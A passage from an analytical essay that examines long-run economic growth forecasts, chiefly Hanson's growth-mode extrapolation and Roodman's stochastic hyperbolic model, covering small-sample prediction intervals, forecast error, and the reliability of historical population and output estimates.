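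The forecast also depends on when hunting began. De Long's graduate course notes, *WEEK 2* (2026), start human history with 10,000 foragers only 75,000 years ago. If their numbers reached 4 million by 10,000 BCE, they doubled about every 7,000 years, and growth under farming was about 8 times as fast as under hunting, not 246 times. Hanson's method would then give a next doubling time of about nine months instead of 1.3 weeks. De Long may be counting only the ancestors of people alive today, while Hanson counts all early humans. Both counts are reasonable, and the choice between them changes the predicted doubling time by a factor of thirty.

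The ratio for brains is weaker evidence still, since brain size is not economic output. In a 2024 debate with Liron Shapira, a writer and podcaster who thinks advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, Hanson said he had looked for something that was growing before humans and later turned out to matter. He said brain size was the best thing he could find and that he was happy to drop it (Shapira 2024, *Robin Hanson AI X-Risk Debate Highlights and Analysis*). Without it, the sample has two transitions.

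The transitions to farming and industry also differed in how suddenly they came. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* looks for times when world output doubled within some period without having first doubled over a period four times as long. For example, a 50-year doubling counts if output had not already doubled within a 200-year period. The only cases fall between 4000 and 3000 BCE and, most likely, between 10,000 and 4000 BCE, around the spread of farming. The industrial revolution was gradual enough that slower doublings always came first. Hanson's estimates of a, 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry, also suggest that the transition to farming was more sudden. How much warning there would be of a third transition depends on which of the two it resembles.

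Hanson has argued that they were more alike than this. In his Overcoming Bias post *Testing My Growth Model*, he predicts that growth sped up smoothly from about 100,000 years ago until farming was at nearly full speed 5,000 years ago, much as it did between 1600 and 1900. He points to archaeological finds that make the change look gradual, including stone-tipped spears 200,000 years older than expected and a 20,000-year-old settlement in Jordan with artefacts typical of much later villages. These finds are evidence against a sudden revolution in human behaviour 50,000 years ago, which would have contradicted the model. They are weaker evidence for growth modes, because a single acceleration throughout history would also look gradual. Hanson concedes that data on the early eras are "pretty poor".

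A shared cause would be a better reason to expect a third transition like the other two. Hanson suggests that a faster mode may become feasible only once the economy passes a certain size, density or level of technology. This would make growth modes more like Norton's bismuth than his wax. But he offers it as the simplest of several models and doesn't test it. According to the notes for a 2014 *Superintelligence Reading Group* on Nick Bostrom's book about machine intelligence, it is unclear what was so special about the two periods. The notes add that an explanation must also show why growth did not change mode at other times in history when people invented important things. Writing and printing are two such inventions.

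### Are there better guides?

Hanson claims only that the earlier transitions are "some of the few concrete guides available" to what another one might look like. He doesn't say that they are the only guides, or that they show whether another will come.

Economic theory is one alternative to extrapolating from the record. The paper in which Hanson projects a doubling time of two weeks also mentions formal models of an economy in which machines do most of the work. In these models, the doubling time falls to "a year or so, or even much less". A year is more than twenty times as long as two weeks. Such models have their own problems, but someone who uses one is not ignoring the evidence.

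Recent growth is also a pattern, and it would be just as foolish to ignore it. Hanson himself notes in IEEE Spectrum that growth was fairly steady from 1950 to 2003, with no sign of acceleration, despite a great deal of new technology. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* leaves open whether a forecaster should focus on thousands of years of acceleration or on decades of slower growth. The advice not to ignore patterns can't settle this, because it applies to both.

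This also makes it less clear what the fourth premise requires. Suppose a witness saw a car for one second on a dark night and thinks it was blue. A jury should hear this testimony but may reasonably give it almost no weight. Similarly, someone who has looked at Hanson's ratios and decided that they are very weak evidence about the next doubling time has not ignored them. Karnofsky comes close to this position in Cold Takes, where he sees no very strong reason to think that growth modes follow any particular pattern in their timing or speed. He accepts Hanson's extrapolation only as a reasonable best guess at what to expect if they do.

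### Shapira's objection and Hanson's reply

In 2023 Hanson repeated the forecast in a post on the risks of artificial intelligence. He wrote that if past trends continue, the world economy will probably enter another transition within the next few centuries. The transition would last roughly a decade, after which output might double "every few months or faster". He saw its length as a reason for calm, since ten years would give people time to notice and fix dangerous systems.

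Shapira (2023), in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, replied that he could see the trend but not the rule that allowed Hanson to extend it. He asked whether humanity would survive if the United States accidentally dropped a 100-megaton nuclear bomb on New York. A sensible person would consider the energy of the blast, the area it would destroy and the effect on the rest of the economy. Nobody would cite the slower pace of past economic transitions as evidence that the bomb couldn't do so much damage within minutes.

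The trend obviously doesn't apply to the bomb, but Shapira asks how we know this. He suspects that we first work out what the bomb would do from what we know about bombs, and only then decide whether the trend is relevant. If the trend gives a very different forecast, we call the bomb a freak event and set the trend aside. If the forecasts are close, we count the trend as supporting evidence. Either way, our forecast already rests on causal reasoning. Shapira allows that past cases can correct a known bias, as when people who always underestimate how long their projects will take look up how long earlier ones took, but he doesn't think this makes trends a reliable guide in general.

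Hanson replied in the comments: "You complain that my estimating rates from historical trends is arbitrary." But he said Shapira offered no other basis for estimating them and appealed only to uncertainty. Shapira answered that computer science gives reasons to expect very capable AI designs to be fairly simple, and so perhaps not far off.

The bomb is an extreme example, and Hanson could easily exclude it by limiting his pattern to lasting increases in the growth rate of the whole economy. But that limit would not resolve his disagreement with Shapira about whether advanced AI would be another innovation that spreads through the economy, as farming and industry did, or something that could overpower the economy from outside. Output figures don't show which it would be, so Shapira is right that Hanson needs some view about causes before he can apply the trend.

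Hanson is right that a critic who wants to use a different rate should say where it comes from. Shapira's point about simple designs concerns how soon powerful AI might arrive, and includes no estimate of how fast the economy would then grow. But a critic doesn't have to supply a rival number. If someone estimates from a blurred photograph that a building is 212 metres tall, a person with no better photograph can still fairly object that this one only supports a range of 50 to 500 metres. Hanson's two models spread the next doubling time over about two orders of magnitude, so a critic can reasonably respond to the two-week figure by saying that neither of them knows what the next doubling time will be.

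In the 2024 debate, Shapira asked whether Hanson's method, applied at the dawn of humanity, would have foreseen what humans were about to do. Hanson answered that an observer who noticed early human culture might have predicted that growth would accelerate, but perhaps not that it would do so in steps. He added that the prediction would depend on which statistics the observer tracked. An observer who tracked mammals as a whole, for example, could have missed humans altogether.

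### If all four premises are true

Suppose that history does divide into modes, that the transitions are alike, that there are few other guides, and that nobody has better evidence. It would then be a mistake to rule out much faster growth on the grounds that the economy has always grown at about 3% a year. The growth rate has changed enormously at least twice, and for most of the time before each change people had no reason to expect it. AI Impacts similarly concludes that, at a minimum, the historical record is consistent with extreme increases in the growth rate.

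The premises would also support a best guess that a new mode of growth, if one comes, would be much faster than the present one, quite possibly by a factor of a hundred or more.

Even if true, the premises would not show how likely a new mode is. The second premise is that transitions resemble one another when they happen, which could be true even if there is never another. Hanson makes his projection conditional on the economy being able to move to a faster mode, and he accepts that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits. To estimate the probability of a new mode, a forecaster would have to know how often an economy that could have changed mode failed to do so, and a list of past transitions doesn't include those failures. The date is even harder to estimate, since the same method has produced dates from 1963 to 2162.

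Hanson seems to have wanted to claim about this much. His article, as published in IEEE Spectrum, opens with the expectation that our grandchildren's economy will follow a discontinuity "more dramatic" than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. On his blog, Hanson called this a bit too bold and quoted the last draft he had sent, in which that economy "may follow" a discontinuity "just as dramatic". The four premises are enough to support the draft's claim.

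## How much evidence a short series contains

Hanson's series has 54 data points, but his forecast of the next growth mode depends on the transitions between earlier modes. Only two have occurred among human economies, or three if the growth of animal brains counts as an earlier mode. The 54 points help measure growth within each mode, but they don't increase the number of transitions.

### Data points and independent observations

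If a thermometer reads two degrees too high, reading it 54 times gives 54 data points that are all two degrees too high. Statisticians describe this with the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give an equally accurate answer. For the average of n measurements, where every pair has the same correlation r, it is:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

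With 54 measurements and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 1.96. A million such measurements would be worth only 2.

The errors in a model of world output are correlated in a less regular way. Hanson notes that his model's main errors seem to come from fluctuations that last 500 to 1,500 years. If output was above the curve in 700, it was probably above it in 600 and 800 too, so three figures a century apart provide little more evidence than one. Only five to fourteen such fluctuations fit in the roughly 7,000 years since farming became dominant.

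Roodman met a similar problem with recent data. He fitted a model in which growth rises with the size of the economy, using either annual figures after 1950 or one figure per decade. In the series that starts in 1 million BCE, the median date at which output becomes infinite was 2041 with the decadal figures and 2060 with the annual ones. Roodman suspects that annual data contain booms and slumps that soon reverse, and that the model wrongly counts these as evidence about long-run growth. He mildly prefers the decadal version.

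The effective sample size also depends on the question. We have dozens of good observations for judging whether the world economy now grows at 3% or 4% a year, but only two for estimating how much growth speeds up when the growth mode changes.

### Predicting the next speed-up

In Hanson's preferred model, the growth rate doubled 7.9 times between hunting and farming and 7.2 times between farming and industry. Suppose these speed-ups and the next one are exchangeable. The next one is then equally likely to be the smallest, the middle or the largest of the three, so it has a one in three chance of falling between the other two. With n past values, the next falls outside their range only if it is the smallest or the largest of all n + 1, so:

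probability of falling within the past range = (n − 1) / (n + 1)

Hanson's projected doubling times of 1.3 and 2.3 weeks come from these two speed-ups. Even if a new mode arrives and the cases are exchangeable, the chance that its doubling time will fall between those two figures is only one in three. Including the change from brain growth to hunting, a speed-up of 7.3 doublings, does not change the range but raises the chance to one in two. A forecaster would need 39 past transitions to raise it to 95%.

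This argument doesn't show how far outside the range the next value might fall. For that, a forecaster has to assume a shape for the distribution. If the speed-ups, measured in doublings, follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the 95% prediction interval is:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here s is the standard deviation of the past values, a measure of their spread. The multiplier t accounts for estimating that spread from only a few values, and it is very large when n is 2.

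| | Human transitions only (7.9, 7.2) | With brains (7.3, 7.9, 7.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.55 | 7.47 |
| s | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| t | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| Interval, in doublings | −0.15 to 15.3 | 5.6 to 9.3 |
| Speed-up factor | 0.9 to 39,000 | 48 to 650 |
| Next doubling time, starting from 6.3 years | 7 years to 85 minutes | 7 weeks to 3.5 days |

The two human transitions are therefore compatible with anything from slightly slower growth to an economy that doubles in less than an hour and a half. The forecast looks precise only after adding the brains, which are a doubtful case. Most of the improvement comes from the drop in t, which alone would have narrowed the interval to between 31 and 1,100.

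The interval also depends on which third case the forecaster adds. Finney (2000), in *Re: Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, a message to a mailing list, quoted a March 2000 draft of Hanson's paper. That draft included an extra mode before farming and had three speed-ups of 3.4, 7.2 and 7.2 doublings. The same formula gives these an interval from a 31-fold slowdown to a 117,000-fold speed-up. Three weeks later, Hanson (2000), in a message to the same list, announced a revision with newer estimates of prehistoric population. It dropped the extra mode and used animal brains as the earlier case. The revision was reasonable, since the old population figures were forty-year-old speculations from a single source. But changing a few prehistoric figures and adding brains turned a nearly useless interval into a fairly narrow one.

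The draft also shows how misleading two cases can be. Its last two speed-ups were both 7.2 doublings, so a forecaster who used only those would get an interval of zero width and have to predict exactly 7.2 again. The formula is right 95% of the time over many repetitions, but in some of them the two cases are close together by chance, which makes the interval far too narrow.

Hanson's other model, the sum of exponentials, does not give as precise a result, even when brains are included. Its four speed-ups are 7.2, 8.1, 3.9 and 1.9 doublings, and the interval runs from a 32-fold slowdown to a 48,000-fold speed-up.

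### How errors grow with the horizon

A short record causes larger forecast errors the further ahead a forecaster looks. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derive the size of the error for a random walk with drift, a model they then test on the costs of 53 technologies. In this model, when applied to output, the logarithm of output changes each year by a fixed amount, the drift, plus a random shock with variance σ². The shocks are permanent, so a bad year also lowers output in every later year.

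The forecaster doesn't know the drift, so she averages the last m annual changes and projects that average τ years ahead. Her forecast can go wrong in two ways:

- **Future shocks.** There will be τ of them, each with variance σ², so together they contribute τσ².
- **A wrong drift.** An average of m changes has variance σ²/m. She multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ², so this contributes τ²σ²/m.

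Past and future shocks are independent, so the variances add up:

variance of the forecast error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

For a forecast 20 years ahead, five past changes give an error variance of (20 + 400/5)σ² = 100σ², so a typical error is 10σ. With fifty past changes, the variance is (20 + 400/50)σ² = 28σ² and a typical error is 5.3σ. Even an infinitely long record would leave a typical error of 4.5σ, because nobody can foresee the shocks. Error in the estimated drift accounts for 80% of the variance with five changes and 29% with fifty.

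The forecaster usually has to estimate σ from the same few changes. Farmer and Lafond show that this multiplies the expected squared error, relative to the estimated variance, by (m − 1)/(m − 3), which is 2 for five changes and about 1.04 for fifty. Suppose she estimates σ at 2% a year and expects output to double in 20 years. With fifty past changes, her 95% range runs from 1.6 to 2.5 times present output. With five, it runs from 1.15 to 3.5 times, which covers both near-stagnation and a boom.

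More frequent data don't help much. The average annual change is just the total change divided by the number of years, so the figures in between cancel out. If a forecaster replaces annual figures with monthly ones, the number of past changes, m, and the forecast horizon, τ, both become twelve times larger, while the variance of each shock becomes twelve times smaller, so the forecast error stays the same. The extra points improve the estimate of σ, but the accuracy of the drift depends on how long the record is compared with the horizon.

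The formula also applies to growth modes if each step is a change of mode. After two changes, the variance of the forecast error is σ²(1 + 1/2) for the next mode, with the same factor of 1 + 1/n as in the prediction interval, and 4σ² for two modes ahead. The correction for estimating σ requires more than three past changes, because with two or three the expected squared error relative to the estimated variance is infinite.

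### Where the early figures come from

The calculations so far treat the data as correct. Most population figures before 1500 come from the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, which Roodman uses directly and Maddison used extensively. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane examines the atlas in detail in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), and quotes its assurance that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often." The atlas gives population figures for Burma back to 400 BCE, but its only quantitative sources for the country are a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 onwards.

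The atlas also relies on an assumption about the shape of growth. McEvedy and Jones defended their world total for the year 1 partly by saying that it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that everyone agrees describes population growth. The demographer Jean-Noël Biraben complained that most authors get round the uncertainties in this way. If an exponential fits the atlas's figures well, that is partly because of this assumption. This is a particular problem for Hanson, whose farming mode is an exponential fitted to a series that uses those figures.

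The atlas has fewer independent figures than it appears to. Guinnane finds that it gives Afghanistan exactly half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and that the populations of 35% of countries exactly double between the years 1 and 1000. He calls such copies "soft clones". Other economists made "hard clones" by splitting the atlas's regions into modern countries, so that twelve African regions became about fifty countries. Nathan Nunn and Nancy Qian used such data to estimate how much the potato raised population. When Guinnane dropped the African clones from their 1,552 observations, the estimated effect barely changed, from 0.033 to 0.030, but its standard error rose by half and the result was no longer statistically significant. The clones had made the original estimate look more certain than it was, although the effect remained significant when he dropped the clones on every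 continent.

Agreement between sources is also weak evidence that their figures are right. Roodman reports that estimates of world population for the same date rarely differ by more than 30%, but explains that authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. De Long similarly warns, in a 1998 essay reprinted by Equitable Growth as *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (2014), that estimates that agree are not necessarily correct.

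World totals are probably more accurate than Guinnane's examples suggest, because he mainly discusses individual countries. Ancient China and Rome both took censuses, and a mistake about Burma hardly affects the world total. Independent mistakes about many countries would also partly cancel out, but mistakes from assuming the same growth rate for many countries would not.

Income is even harder to measure. De Long jokes that, lacking data, "we can make data up out of thin air" by inferring from slow population growth that people lived close to subsistence. Skeletons cited in Equitable Growth's reprint give this inference some independent support. They show that men in preindustrial farming societies averaged about 63 inches tall, against 69 today, which suggests poor nutrition. This is good evidence that most people were poor, but it can't show whether average income rose or fell by a tenth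 over a given century.

Hanson's series uses De Long's figures, which Roodman compares with estimates Maddison published later. De Long's method implies that income per person rose from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, then rose only slightly by 1500. Maddison found a small fall in the first period and a substantial rise in the second, though his figures are uncertain too.

The prehistoric figures are weaker still. Hanson takes a population of half a million around 750,000 BCE from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss. Roodman noticed that multiplying the area in that paper by its population density gives 9.65 million. He wrote to Weiss, who readily assumed that the paper contained an error. Half a million may still be about right if the error is in the density. But if the total is wrong, there were more people in 750,000 BCE than the 4 million usually assumed for 10,000 BCE, and the steady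 growth of the hunting era disappears. The earlier figure of 10,000 people comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which modern humans descend, and many other people may have been alive at the time.

### How interpolation creates smoothness

Interpolation means filling in missing values between known ones, usually by assuming steady change. Estimates for England show how this can hide changes in growth. In the atlas, England's population grows by 750,000 from 1600 to 1650 and by the same amount from 1650 to 1700. The historians E. A. Wrigley and Roger Schofield instead worked backwards from the 1841 census, using estimates of births, deaths and migration. Guinnane reports that their figures for England and Wales show growth of 0.5% a year in the first half-century and a slight decline in the second.

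Roodman's series has a similar weakness. It contains 21 figures for income per person between 10,000 BCE and 1400, but only three are anchors, and the other 18 rise and fall with population. Roodman points out that this method probably gets the effect of the Black Death wrong. Historians think average income in Europe rose after the plague because fewer people shared the land, but in his series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

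Interpolation also makes forecasts look more reliable than they are. Suppose an economy's growth varies randomly from decade to decade with a standard deviation of 10%, and someone with one figure per decade fills in the years between by assuming steady growth. Each annual change is then a tenth of the decade's change, so the annual shocks appear to have a standard deviation of 1%. If the annual shocks were independent, their standard deviation would have to be about 3.2% to produce 10% over a decade. A forecaster who put the filled-in series into the random-walk formula would therefore underestimate her typical error by a factor of about three. Roodman avoids one widely used population database partly because its evenly spaced interpolations would add "spurious information content".

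De Long introduced further smoothing by averaging each population growth rate with its two neighbours, whatever the length of the periods, before using the rates to infer income. For the year 1, this gives the 13 years from 1 to 14 CE the same weight as the two centuries before them.

### Do errors of a factor of two matter?

One could argue that an error in an early figure matters little when output has grown 46,000-fold. That growth is about 15.5 doublings, and an early figure that is wrong by a factor of two changes the count by only one.

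Roodman tested a version of this reply. He shifted the whole series using the population database's error ranges, which run from 1% for the year 2000 to 25% for 1700 and 100% for 10,000 BCE. Lowering the earliest output figures by a factor of 2.7, and later ones by progressively less, moved his model's median date for infinite output from 2047 to 2050. Raising them by the same factors moved it to 2043. So consistently overestimating or underestimating the early economy makes little difference to his result.

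But the test moves all the early figures in the same direction. An error in a single figure raises growth on one side of the date and lowers it on the other. De Long mentions that Kenneth Blaxter put world population around 5000 BCE at about eight times other estimates. In Roodman's series, output grows by 0.005% a year from 10,000 to 5000 BCE and by 0.07% a year over the next five thousand years. If output in 5000 BCE were eight times larger and everything else stayed the same, growth would be 0.046% in the first period and 0.032% in the second, so the early acceleration would become a slowdown. Blaxter's estimate may well be wrong, but smaller errors could still change which of two periods shows faster growth when their rates are close.

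A factor of two can also matter for Hanson's forecast. Output doubled about nine times in his hunting era, so halving or doubling the starting figure changes that era's growth rate by only about 11%. The best guess for the next speed-up, based on the two human transitions, stays between about 180 and 200 times. But the upper end of the prediction interval ranges from about 11,000 to 150,000 times, because it depends on the small difference between two speed-ups. The reply therefore holds for the great increase in growth over the whole record, but it fails when a forecast depends on when growth changed, whether it changed in steps, or how similar the steps were.

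### Choosing eras in hindsight

Even perfect data would not settle where one era ends and the next begins. Suppose the growth rate rises irregularly for thousands of years, and a historian who can see the whole record divides it wherever growth rose most. Every boundary will be a large speed-up, because the historian chose the boundaries that way. Growth within each era will look fairly steady, because the biggest changes are at the boundaries. Both patterns would appear even if the economy had no distinct growth modes.

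In 1947 the French writer François Meyer drew up a different list, which according to Roodman dated the starts of great upswings in human development to 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, so each is roughly 40% as long as the one before. Extending this pattern would put the next upswing around 2010. Meyer's pattern is at least as regular as Hanson's, but it has two upswings between the arrival of farming and the arrival of industry, where Hanson's has none. People also tend to remember more events from recent centuries than from ancient ones, so great events can seem to become more frequent even if they happened at a constant rate.

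The way a forecaster draws the graph can add to the impression. Hanson plots output against the logarithm of the number of years before 2050, a date he calls somewhat arbitrary. This stretches out recent decades and squeezes ancient millennia together. When Finney asked why the next transition looked so different from the earlier ones on this graph, Hanson (2000) replied that the difference came from the choice of 2050, and that another date would change how the graph looks.

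The historians who divided the past into hunting, farming and industry already knew how growth had turned out, and other divisions are possible. Hanson notes that economists have also modelled the rise of cities as a transition between growth modes. Counting it would give a forecaster another case, but it would also split the speed-up from hunting to industry into three steps instead of two. The average step, which is the best guess for the next one, would fall from about 190-fold to about 33-fold. Hanson's method would then give a next doubling time of about ten weeks instead of about two weeks.

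## Why different curves fit the same past and disagree about the future

Instead of dividing history into eras, a forecaster can fit one curve to the whole record. The usual choice is a hyperbolic curve, which fits twelve thousand years of world output well and reaches infinity around the middle of this century. Other curves fit much of the same record but imply steady growth or a gradual slowdown.

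### One equation, several futures

Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted this equation to world population in 1960, and Roodman builds on it:

dy/dt = s × y^(1+B)

Here dy/dt is the amount the economy adds per year. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, g = s × y^B. If B is zero, g is the constant s, so growth is exponential.

If B is positive, the easiest way to see what happens is to track x = y^(−B), which shrinks as the economy grows. The chain rule of calculus gives its rate of change:

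dx/dt = −B × y^(−B−1) × dy/dt = −B × s

The powers of y cancel out, so x falls by the same amount every year, like the water in a tank with a steady leak, and reaches zero on a definite date. When x is zero, y is infinite. The time left is the present value of x divided by its yearly fall:

time left = y^(−B) / (B × s) = 1 / (B × g)

This is finite for any positive B, however small.

Roodman estimates B at about 0.55. If the economy is growing at 3% a year, the curve will reach infinity in 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. Counting from 2020, that is around 2081. But Roodman's fitted model gives a median date of 2047. For the curve to reach infinity in 27 years, growth in 2020 would have to be 1/(0.55 × 27), or nearly 7%, about twice its actual rate.

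The two dates differ because the equation calculates growth from the size of the economy, without using its actual growth rate. With Roodman's estimates of s and B, it gives growth of 1.7% in 1950, 3.1% in 1973 and 7.1% in 2019. Actual growth averaged 4.9% a year between 1950 and 1973 and 3.7% after 2000. The 2047 date therefore depends on an acceleration that should already have happened but hasn't.

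The next table shows what different values of B imply for an economy with a size of 100 and a growth rate of 3% a year today. If B is −1, the economy adds the same amount every year, so its percentage growth rate falls.

| B | 10 years ago | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (equal steps) | 70 | 130 | 190 | 250 |
| 0 (exponential) | 74 | 135 | 246 | 448 |
| 0.55 | 76 | 139 | 346 | 2,378 |
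| 1 | 77 | 143 | 1,000 | infinite after 33 years |

The choice of curve hardly matters for a ten-year forecast, because over ten years in either direction the curves differ by about as much as a few bad years or a revision of the statistics could change the figures. But a fifty-year forecast depends almost entirely on the choice, because by then the exponential economy is less than a fifth the size of the one with B at 0.55.

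A close fit to the past doesn't solve the problem. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) includes a simple hyperbola fitted to world GDP from the year 1 to 1973:

GDP = 227,906 / (1987 − year)

The result is in billions of 1990 dollars. The curve accounts for 99.56% of the variation in the data (R² = 0.9956), but it reaches infinity in 1987, when actual output was about $25 trillion.

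The curve doesn't fit the past very well. For 1820 it gives $1,365 billion, nearly twice the $741 billion in Roodman's series. This error hardly affects R², which depends on squared errors in dollars, because $600 billion is small next to the $16 trillion of output in 1973. Percentage errors matter more for forecasting growth rates, and by that measure the curve is poor for most of the period.

### Adding randomness

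A smooth curve leaves no room for events like the Black Death. Roodman therefore borrowed methods that financial economists use to model share prices, and built a model in which random shocks continually push the economy off its path. Informally, the model is:

growth rate = s × y^B + δ + random shock

The term δ allows for steady decay, such as lost knowledge or worn-out tools, and turns out to be tiny. The shocks matter more because each one changes the size of the economy and therefore its later growth. With B at 0.55, a plague that halved output would also cut the feedback part of the growth rate by about a third. Random shocks alone can change the date of takeoff by thousands of years. In one of Roodman's simulated histories, output becomes infinite by 3000 BCE, while in others it is still finite in 5000 CE.

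Earlier researchers, including the economist Michael Kremer, had fitted growth equations without working out how a shock in one decade affects the next. Roodman tested Kremer's method and his own on simulated histories with a known value of B. Kremer's method produced estimates of B that were almost three times as spread out. Because Roodman's model generated the histories, this shows that his method uses the data more efficiently if his model is right.

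Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the record. "Explosion" here means that output reaches infinity.

| Data | Estimate of B | Median explosion year | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 years |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 years |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 years |
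| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 years |

He mildly prefers the last version, partly because it starts after the development of language, which may have changed how technology spreads. The three figures before 10,000 BCE strongly affect some results. When he includes them and uses one figure per decade after 1950, 61% of histories that begin with the earliest figure never explode. When he starts in 10,000 BCE, almost all histories explode.

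Starting from output in 2019, the preferred version of Roodman's model gives a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that output will never explode to infinity. Infinite output is impossible, so the model assigns a probability of almost 1 to something that can't happen. Roodman accepts this and treats the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves out something that becomes important as growth speeds up.

The same long acceleration could lead to three different outcomes, depending on what the missing factor is. If it is only the time inventions take to spread, output could still become enormous. Korotayev, who also finds that simple hyperbolic functions describe long-run history well, argues that the date at which such a curve becomes infinite more likely marks the point where the pace of change starts to slow. In one of Roodman's simulations, the economy takes off much as before, but growth uses up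 natural resources faster than sunlight can renew them, and output collapses to zero.

### What the range around 2047 leaves out

Roodman's median date for the explosion is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side, or roughly 2031 to 2063. This range is for the median, not for the explosion itself. Even if we knew the median exactly, the explosion would come later in half of the simulated histories, and much later in some.

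His graphs of simulated futures also include the random shocks and the uncertainty in the estimates of s, B and the other parameters. But they leave out what he calls "uncertainty about the correct structure of the model". Someone who gives the equation a one in three chance of being roughly right should put the chance of an explosion by 2047 much lower than 50%, unless other models also imply one.

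The range also depends on decisions Roodman made before estimating anything. His four versions of the data give medians from 2041 to 2073. He tied the size of the shocks to B because this let him solve the equation exactly, but he warns that this choice may misrepresent how random economic history has been.

Roodman posted the technical paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026 without updating the forecast. The paper is still dated June 2020, its data end in 2019 and its median is still 2047. The International Monetary Fund forecasts 3.1% growth for 2026, less than half the rate that the fitted equation gives even for the smaller economy of 2019.

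### How the model did on past data

Roodman chose his model's parameters to make the actual history as likely as possible, so it is not surprising that this history falls near the middle of the model's simulations. When he starts 10,000 simulated histories in 10,000 BCE, actual output stays mostly between their 40th and 60th percentiles.

A harder test uses only the data available at the time. Roodman fitted the model to figures up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He then added the figure for 1820 and simulated growth to 1870, and continued in this way up to 2019. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though the data used to fit the model now included earlier industrial growth. If the model were correct, the chance of three such results in a row anywhere among the 14 dates he tested would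 be only about 1%. Roodman concludes that 19th-century growth probably broke with the past.

The errors since 1990 are in the opposite direction. The last four results are all low, because growth has been slower and steadier than the earlier record implied. When Roodman stopped the series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding figures up to 2019 moved it to 2047. So the predicted explosion was 31 years away in 2000 and still 28 years away in 2019.

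Roodman also ran a more formal test on the model fitted to all the data. If the model is right, the percentiles of the observations should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one percentile shouldn't help to predict the next. The preferred version passes the first part, though Roodman notes that this may only be because there are just 35 observations. It fails the second part, with a p-value of 0.007, because high percentiles tend to follow high ones and low percentiles low ones. We would expect this kind of pattern if growth sometimes changes for a century or more for reasons that the size of the economy doesn't explain.

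The same equation does worse on other series. For population alone, the median explosion year is 2175. When Roodman fits it to income per person, the median simulated history explodes before 6600 BCE. He argues, reasonably, that the model was designed for total output and suits these series less well. But this means the good fit to total output doesn't extend to its two components, population and income per person.

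### Smooth acceleration or a single change?

In *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Ben Garfinkel examines whether the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the 20th century. This is hyperbolic growth with B equal to 1, the version that Kremer's work supports. He finds very little evidence for it. Growth clearly sped up in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a single change in that period fits the evidence at least as well as an acceleration lasting thousands of years.

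He argues in part that the early data are too poor to show a smooth acceleration. As far as he can tell, Kremer's population figures from 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE ultimately come from "a single speculative paragraph" in a much older book. He therefore looked at other evidence, including radiocarbon dates. Archaeologists count the dated remains, such as charcoal or bones, from each period and use the totals as a rough guide to population. These counts often show separate bursts of rapid growth in different regions rather than one slow acceleration.

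If these bursts were common, average growth before the year 1 may have been faster than the usual figures suggest, perhaps a doubling every 2,000 years. Growth between the years 1 and 1500 would then not have been clearly faster than before, so growth might not have accelerated until modern times.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who disagreed with much of the essay, accepted that this period is a weak point. He noted in the comments that an error of a factor of 1.5 in the population for the year 1 would matter a great deal. In Roodman's series, population grew from 168 million in the year 1 to 438 million in 1500. At that rate, it would grow about 600-fold in ten thousand years, but it grew only 42-fold between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, so growth must have sped up. If the population in the year 1 was really 252 million, the later rate would produce only a 40-fold increase in ten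 thousand years, while the increase between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 would be 63-fold. Growth would then have slowed slightly instead of speeding up.

Christiano did not think this supported a single change. Discarding the figures for those 1,500 years also removes some of the best evidence against smooth acceleration, since growth then was slower than a hyperbolic curve implies. He also doubted that radiocarbon counts could track population while people were changing how they lived and what they made, because people might then leave more remains even if their numbers did not grow. When he simulated growth that accelerated smoothly apart from random shocks, individual runs often looked like two exponentials joined together, so the bursts in the radiocarbon record could be random variation.

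### Which values of B matter?

Roodman replied that Garfinkel was testing too narrow a claim, that B equals 1. The important question is whether B is greater than zero, since any positive value leads to ever faster growth. Evidence that B isn't 1 therefore doesn't count against Roodman's estimate of 0.55.

This is correct, but the size of B still matters for the forecast. At 3% growth, the curve reaches infinity in 33 years if B is 1, 61 years if it is 0.55 and 333 years if it is 0.1. Someone who had shown only that B was positive would know that the curve reaches infinity, but not whether it would do so this century.

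Garfinkel had also estimated B himself, using population figures up to 1700, and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. An economy growing at 3% would reach infinity in 67 years at the top of this range, while its growth would slow at the bottom. He put little weight on the result because the figures are so unreliable. But it shows that the evidence for a positive B comes largely from including the industrial revolution, and Garfinkel asks whether the industrial revolution was part of a longer pattern.

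Roodman's formal test doesn't answer this question. It compares his model with one in which the average growth rate stays the same throughout history, and firmly rejects the constant rate. But hardly anyone defends a constant rate over twelve thousand years. Roodman didn't run the same test against Garfinkel's alternative, in which the growth rate steps up around the industrial revolution. Hanson similarly compared his growth modes with a simple hyperbola that had no random shocks. Each showed that his model was better than a weak alternative, but neither compared growth modes with a hyperbola that allows for random shocks.

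### The cost of extra parameters

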